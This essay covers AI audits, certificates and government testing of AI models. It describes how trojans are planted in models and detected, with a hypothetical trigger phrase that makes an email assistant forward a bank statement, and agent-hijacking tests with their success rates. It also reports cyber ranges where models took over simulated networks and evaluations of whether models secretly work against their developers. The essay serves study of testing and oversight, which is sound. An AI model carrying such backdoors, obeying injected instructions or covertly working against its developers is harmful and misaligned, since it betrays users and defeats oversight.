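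Industry groups objected to the audits. A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said they would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. His reply explains who will audit, but not what standard they will use. Examiners spent years arguing over what the Orange Book meant, even though it was a detailed published standard.

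A coalition of start-ups complained that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). The revenue threshold excludes nearly all such companies. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, thinks the requirements are modest for technology of this scale. He sees audits as a foundation for holding companies accountable, with stronger measures to follow.

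California's Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also accept reports of misconduct by them. With a similar register, Murdoch and colleagues could at least have found out which laboratory approved the payment terminal, though enrolment doesn't ensure that an auditor is competent.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reports in *'Robust Internal Control'*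 (2026).

### Why buyers still want them

The evidence doesn't show that buyers would be better off without certificates. Among organisations that had never held Cyber Essentials, 72 per cent told Pye Tait they used no other security scheme or standard. For many small firms, the realistic alternative to a basic certificate is no outside check.

Certificates also save time. About three quarters of certified organisations said Cyber Essentials made it at least somewhat easier to satisfy customers about their security. An official at the body that advises English family courts on children's welfare said that without the certificate, each customer's questionnaire could take him up to four hours. Some customers still send the full questionnaire, though, and one company said certification widened the scope of security checks but did not make them quicker.

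Preparing for an examination can improve security even if a buyer can learn little from the certificate. According to TRUSTe, every site that earned its seal had to change something first. A company preparing its email assistant for HITRUST might discover that six former employees can still edit the assistant's instructions, and revoke their access.

A certificate also turns a vague assurance into a definite claim that can later be shown to be false. If the email assistant's company advertises "robust security" and leaks a bank statement, the customer has little basis for a complaint. If the company has certified that nothing leaves without the owner's approval, the leak contradicts a written statement, which she can take to a court or a regulator. Edelman would go further and make certifiers liable for their worst mistakes, so that a careless approval would cost them more than the fee they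 earned.

Other kinds of certification may have worked better. Participants in the National Academies workshop suggested studying the US aviation authority, which has certified software for many years. But Khlaaf's contrast with aviation applies here, because the developer of a general-purpose model sells it for thousands of uses and may replace it within months.

For now, AI certificates deserve the most trust when they cover ordinary security controls, which assessors know how to test and which change more slowly than models. They are much weaker evidence of how a model behaves. Insurers could eventually check how reliable certificates are in both areas by comparing insurance claims from certified and uncertified AI vendors of similar size, as they have begun to do for Cyber Essentials. This won't work for the largest developers, because there are only a handful of them and there may be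 no unaudited ones left once the Illinois audits begin.

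## How security agencies came to test AI models, and the dispute over their role

Buyers usually see an AI model only after its developer releases it. A few government bodies test the most capable models before release, often with the safeguards switched off, and some can use secret information about attackers. Most of this testing began after 2023, but US intelligence officials began funding research on sabotaged models several years earlier.

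### Hidden backdoors

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect trojans in AI models. A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone hides in a model and that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. In an early demonstration, a model classified traffic signs correctly in ordinary tests but misclassified a stop sign that carried a simple visual mark.

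Suppose the email assistant's company builds its product on a free model from the internet, and whoever trained that model taught it to forward the owner's latest bank statement whenever an email contains the words "marmalade lighthouse". The company could send it 3,000 hostile newsletters and see no failures, because none of them would contain that phrase.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that an attacker can plant a trojan by altering the training data, the finished weights or the design of the network. The attacker may need to alter very little of the data. In one study they cite, poisoning 0.1 per cent of a language model's initial training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training.

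TrojAI concentrated on finished models, since many organisations get theirs from outside suppliers and can't inspect the training data. Test teams built collections of models, hid trojans in some of them, and challenged researchers to write software that could identify the affected models. NIST hosted a public leaderboard that outsiders could also enter. An early round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered language tasks, malware detectors and, from 2024, large language models. In 2022, a second phase began that also covered removing trojans, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical.

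The Software Engineering Institute supplied one of the four teams that tested trojan detectors. One of its team members, Keltin Grimes, also co-wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which argues for extending cyber red teaming to AI.

One of the researchers' two main methods, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is quick, and it worked best on small models when the researchers had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan were too faint to detect.

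Trigger inversion works backwards from the output. For a model that reads traffic signs, the software might search for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model classify any sign as a speed limit. A clean model usually requires a large change, so an unusually small one, such as a mark in a corner, suggests a trojan. This method takes much more computing, but it was arguably the most successful in the contests, especially as the models grew.

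Neither method solved the problem. Techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and nobody could be certain that they had removed a trojan completely. Large language models accept so many possible inputs that searching for a trigger is infeasible. The trigger may also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase.

The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Software built to detect sabotage can therefore also find ordinary training flaws, which safety engineers would call hazards.

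Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated AI red team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. Their own results imply that such a body couldn't certify a large language model as free of trojans, only report that it had found none.

### Two institutes and a hijacking test

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to Eastern Eye, it doesn't approve or ban models. Developers let it test their models before release, and it shares its findings so that they can strengthen their safeguards. The US government set up its own AI Safety Institute that month, inside NIST.

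*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models and with attracting skilled staff to government despite the lower pay. Several other national institutes use the UK institute's free testing software, Inspect.

The two institutes worked together on agent hijacking, NIST's term for prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. In January 2025, NIST described tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks such as handling email and making bank payments. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. After red-teamers from the UK institute helped design new attacks for this model, the best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

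When the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. They also added more serious goals, including running hostile code and stealing large amounts of data, because an average over trivial and serious tasks can hide the failures that matter most.

### What the new names changed

In February 2025, the UK institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

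The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified in the name of national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute's aims had included transparency, robustness and reliability. CAISI was to support US competitiveness, work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and examine foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

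The change was somewhat smaller than the new names imply. The hijacking tests were security work done before either renaming. The UK institute still studies how AI systems persuade people, which goes well beyond computer security, and features that research on its website.

CAISI's best-known test of foreign models, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with US models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the US models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

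CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the US models did. So it still tested for political slant, at least in Chinese products. CAISI exists partly to promote US industry, which gives it an interest in such results and is a reason to treat them with some caution. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so outsiders can run similar tests.

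### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The influence of security agencies is easiest to see in the UK institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In one called The Last Ones, an agent must complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from exploring it to taking it over. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

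The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It announced results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

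| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Weak | Separate corporate, management and research networks, with automated protection and signed or encrypted internal traffic |
| Route to the goal | A planned attack of 32 steps | No deliberately planted route |
| Result | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

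In Zero Energy, each agent started with a connection to the fictional company's network but no account on it. It had to recover the hash of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows machines in the research network. The successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

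GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time staff used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Several conditions favoured the agents. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, so it resembled few real companies.

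The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance might have improved them. That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, but not of their chances against a defended company, since the router mistake may have let them skip a difficult step.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks without human help. He also thought many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

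Haigh advised organisations to assume that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is out of date. He also wants them to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to disconnect old systems that they can't monitor. He acknowledged that none of this advice is new, and he thinks the necessary tools and standards already exist.

This is good evidence for involving a security agency. The institute could show that a model had taken over a simulated network, but the NCSC sees how British organisations protect themselves in practice, so it could explain what the result meant for them and advise them on how to respond.

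### The secret benchmark

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a more direct role. The order requires several agencies, including the NSA, to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

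The order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before release (The National Law Review, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence.

Under the Orange Book, the NSA used published criteria to grade how far a buyer could trust a product. The new benchmark is secret, and a high score means the model is good at hacking. A model could pass the threshold whether or not it follows its instructions, so the designation isn't assurance in the older sense.

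In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy has a purpose, because a published benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that hardly anyone can check how the agencies use it. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the government's auditors a role. Even security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure may not learn the results.

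At about the same time, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it still wasn't publishing its assessments.

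By then it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also had no permanent director. The White House had removed one after four days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An earlier CNA report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, described a plan to move three senior officials there. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

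Some people think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell which side is right. A comparison like the one with DeepSeek would be much less useful if it were kept secret, because outsiders couldn't repeat it or object to the choice of tests.

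### What the agencies offer and what they leave out

Supporters of government testing cite expertise first. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies left out. The UK institute also had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

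CAISI's regular budget was $10 million in the 2026 financial year. A bill in Congress would double that and give the centre a basis in law. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, believes the work needs about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The agencies also get access that outside testers, such as university teams looking for jailbreaks, rarely have. In May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none, and its agreements allowed testing in classified settings. However, the number of evaluations doesn't show what CAISI found or whether the developers changed anything.

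Heidy Khlaaf, who made the case for safety engineering, has since criticized the national-security framing of AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written with Sarah Myers West. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The paper starts from the risk thresholds that governments adopted for nuclear and other dangerous systems during the Cold War. A threshold is the most risk to human life that society will accept from a system, and engineers have to show that the system stays within it.

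Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced such thresholds with vaguer ideas of safety. The companies justify this by pointing to an arms race and to speculative threats to human existence. They argue that, as a result, armed forces adopt AI models that wouldn't meet the requirements for other military equipment, which makes the country less secure. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI models to meet the same assurance requirements as any other safety-critical or defence system.

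Khlaaf and Myers West think talk of national security has lowered the standard of proof. Their remedy would be demanding, because a risk threshold is useful only if somebody can estimate how often the system will fail, which is still an unsolved problem for machine learning. Applied strictly, the remedy might keep language models out of weapons and power stations for years, which they would probably consider the right outcome.

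The narrower scope is a different problem. When the hospital's triage model misses a heart attack, no hacker, weapon or foreign power is involved, so neither Zero Energy nor the NSA's benchmark would find the mistake. That is acceptable if a medical regulator examines the model instead, but dangerous if ministers or buyers hear that the government has "tested" the underlying model and assume somebody has checked it for their use.

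White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, have instead warned that overzealous government testing could delay new models and hold back innovation.

### The access dispute of September 2026

The UK institute cannot require anyone to hand over a model. It depends on agreements with companies, most of them American, and this dependence became a problem in September 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to a group of US organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the UK institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but pointed out that no organisation outside the US had received the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

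On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House didn't immediately respond.

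The US official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before American companies shared the models with partners. The official called this the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The UK's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits that description only if US agencies had reviewed the model first.

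Anthropic's announcement gives some support to many people's assumption that the request explained the restriction on Mythos 5.1, but it doesn't prove that the government had ordered the restriction. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, the Greek news site Enikos.gr reports in *ΗΠΑ*.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, and by 11 October the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days.

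The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also announced in October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. According to The Indian Express, the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked about access more generally, Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. This was a prediction, not confirmation that the models had arrived.

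The Zero Energy results in December provided better evidence, showing that the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute said it planned to run the same test on other companies' models.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter | Confirmed |
| The White House asked both companies to withhold new models from UK testers | Unnamed US and British officials | Reported |
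| This request is why the institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 | The timing, and Anthropic's remark about working with the government | Plausible but unproven |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph's report | Reported |
| The institute has tested newer models since then | Narayan on Gemini 4 Argon, and the December results for GPT-6.2 Astra | Confirmed for these two models |
| The institute has received Mythos 5.1 | None of these statements mentions it | Unknown |

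The US government's reasoning makes sense for a model that can break into computer networks. If its agencies learn first what the model can do, they can repair their own systems before more people have it. A short delay for foreign testers would do little harm if the developer postponed the release until they had finished. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US customers without waiting, so the UK institute lost its chance to find flaws beforehand. Those customers may have been worse off as a result, given how many flaws the institute had found in earlier models.

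A law might not remove the UK's dependence. If Parliament required developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, the US government could still forbid US companies to comply. Earlier in 2026 it had used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. A developer facing both rules might not offer the model to British customers. Narayan seemed to recognise the difficulty when he said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

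The institute isn't asking for such a law. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's report, says that the institute doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers. It wants to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later form the basis of technical standards.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose giving it a wider role so that it depends less on early access. It could help write the requirements for British companies that test AI systems for critical infrastructure, and the UK's accreditation service could then certify the companies that met them. It could also do more research on verification, where it might be trusted as an intermediary because it is outside both AI superpowers. This would need a political decision to widen its mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

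Government agencies also compete with private evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. This work goes well beyond running a finished model through a simulated network. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and decides what each needs to see, so they rely on a developer's consent, as the UK institute does.
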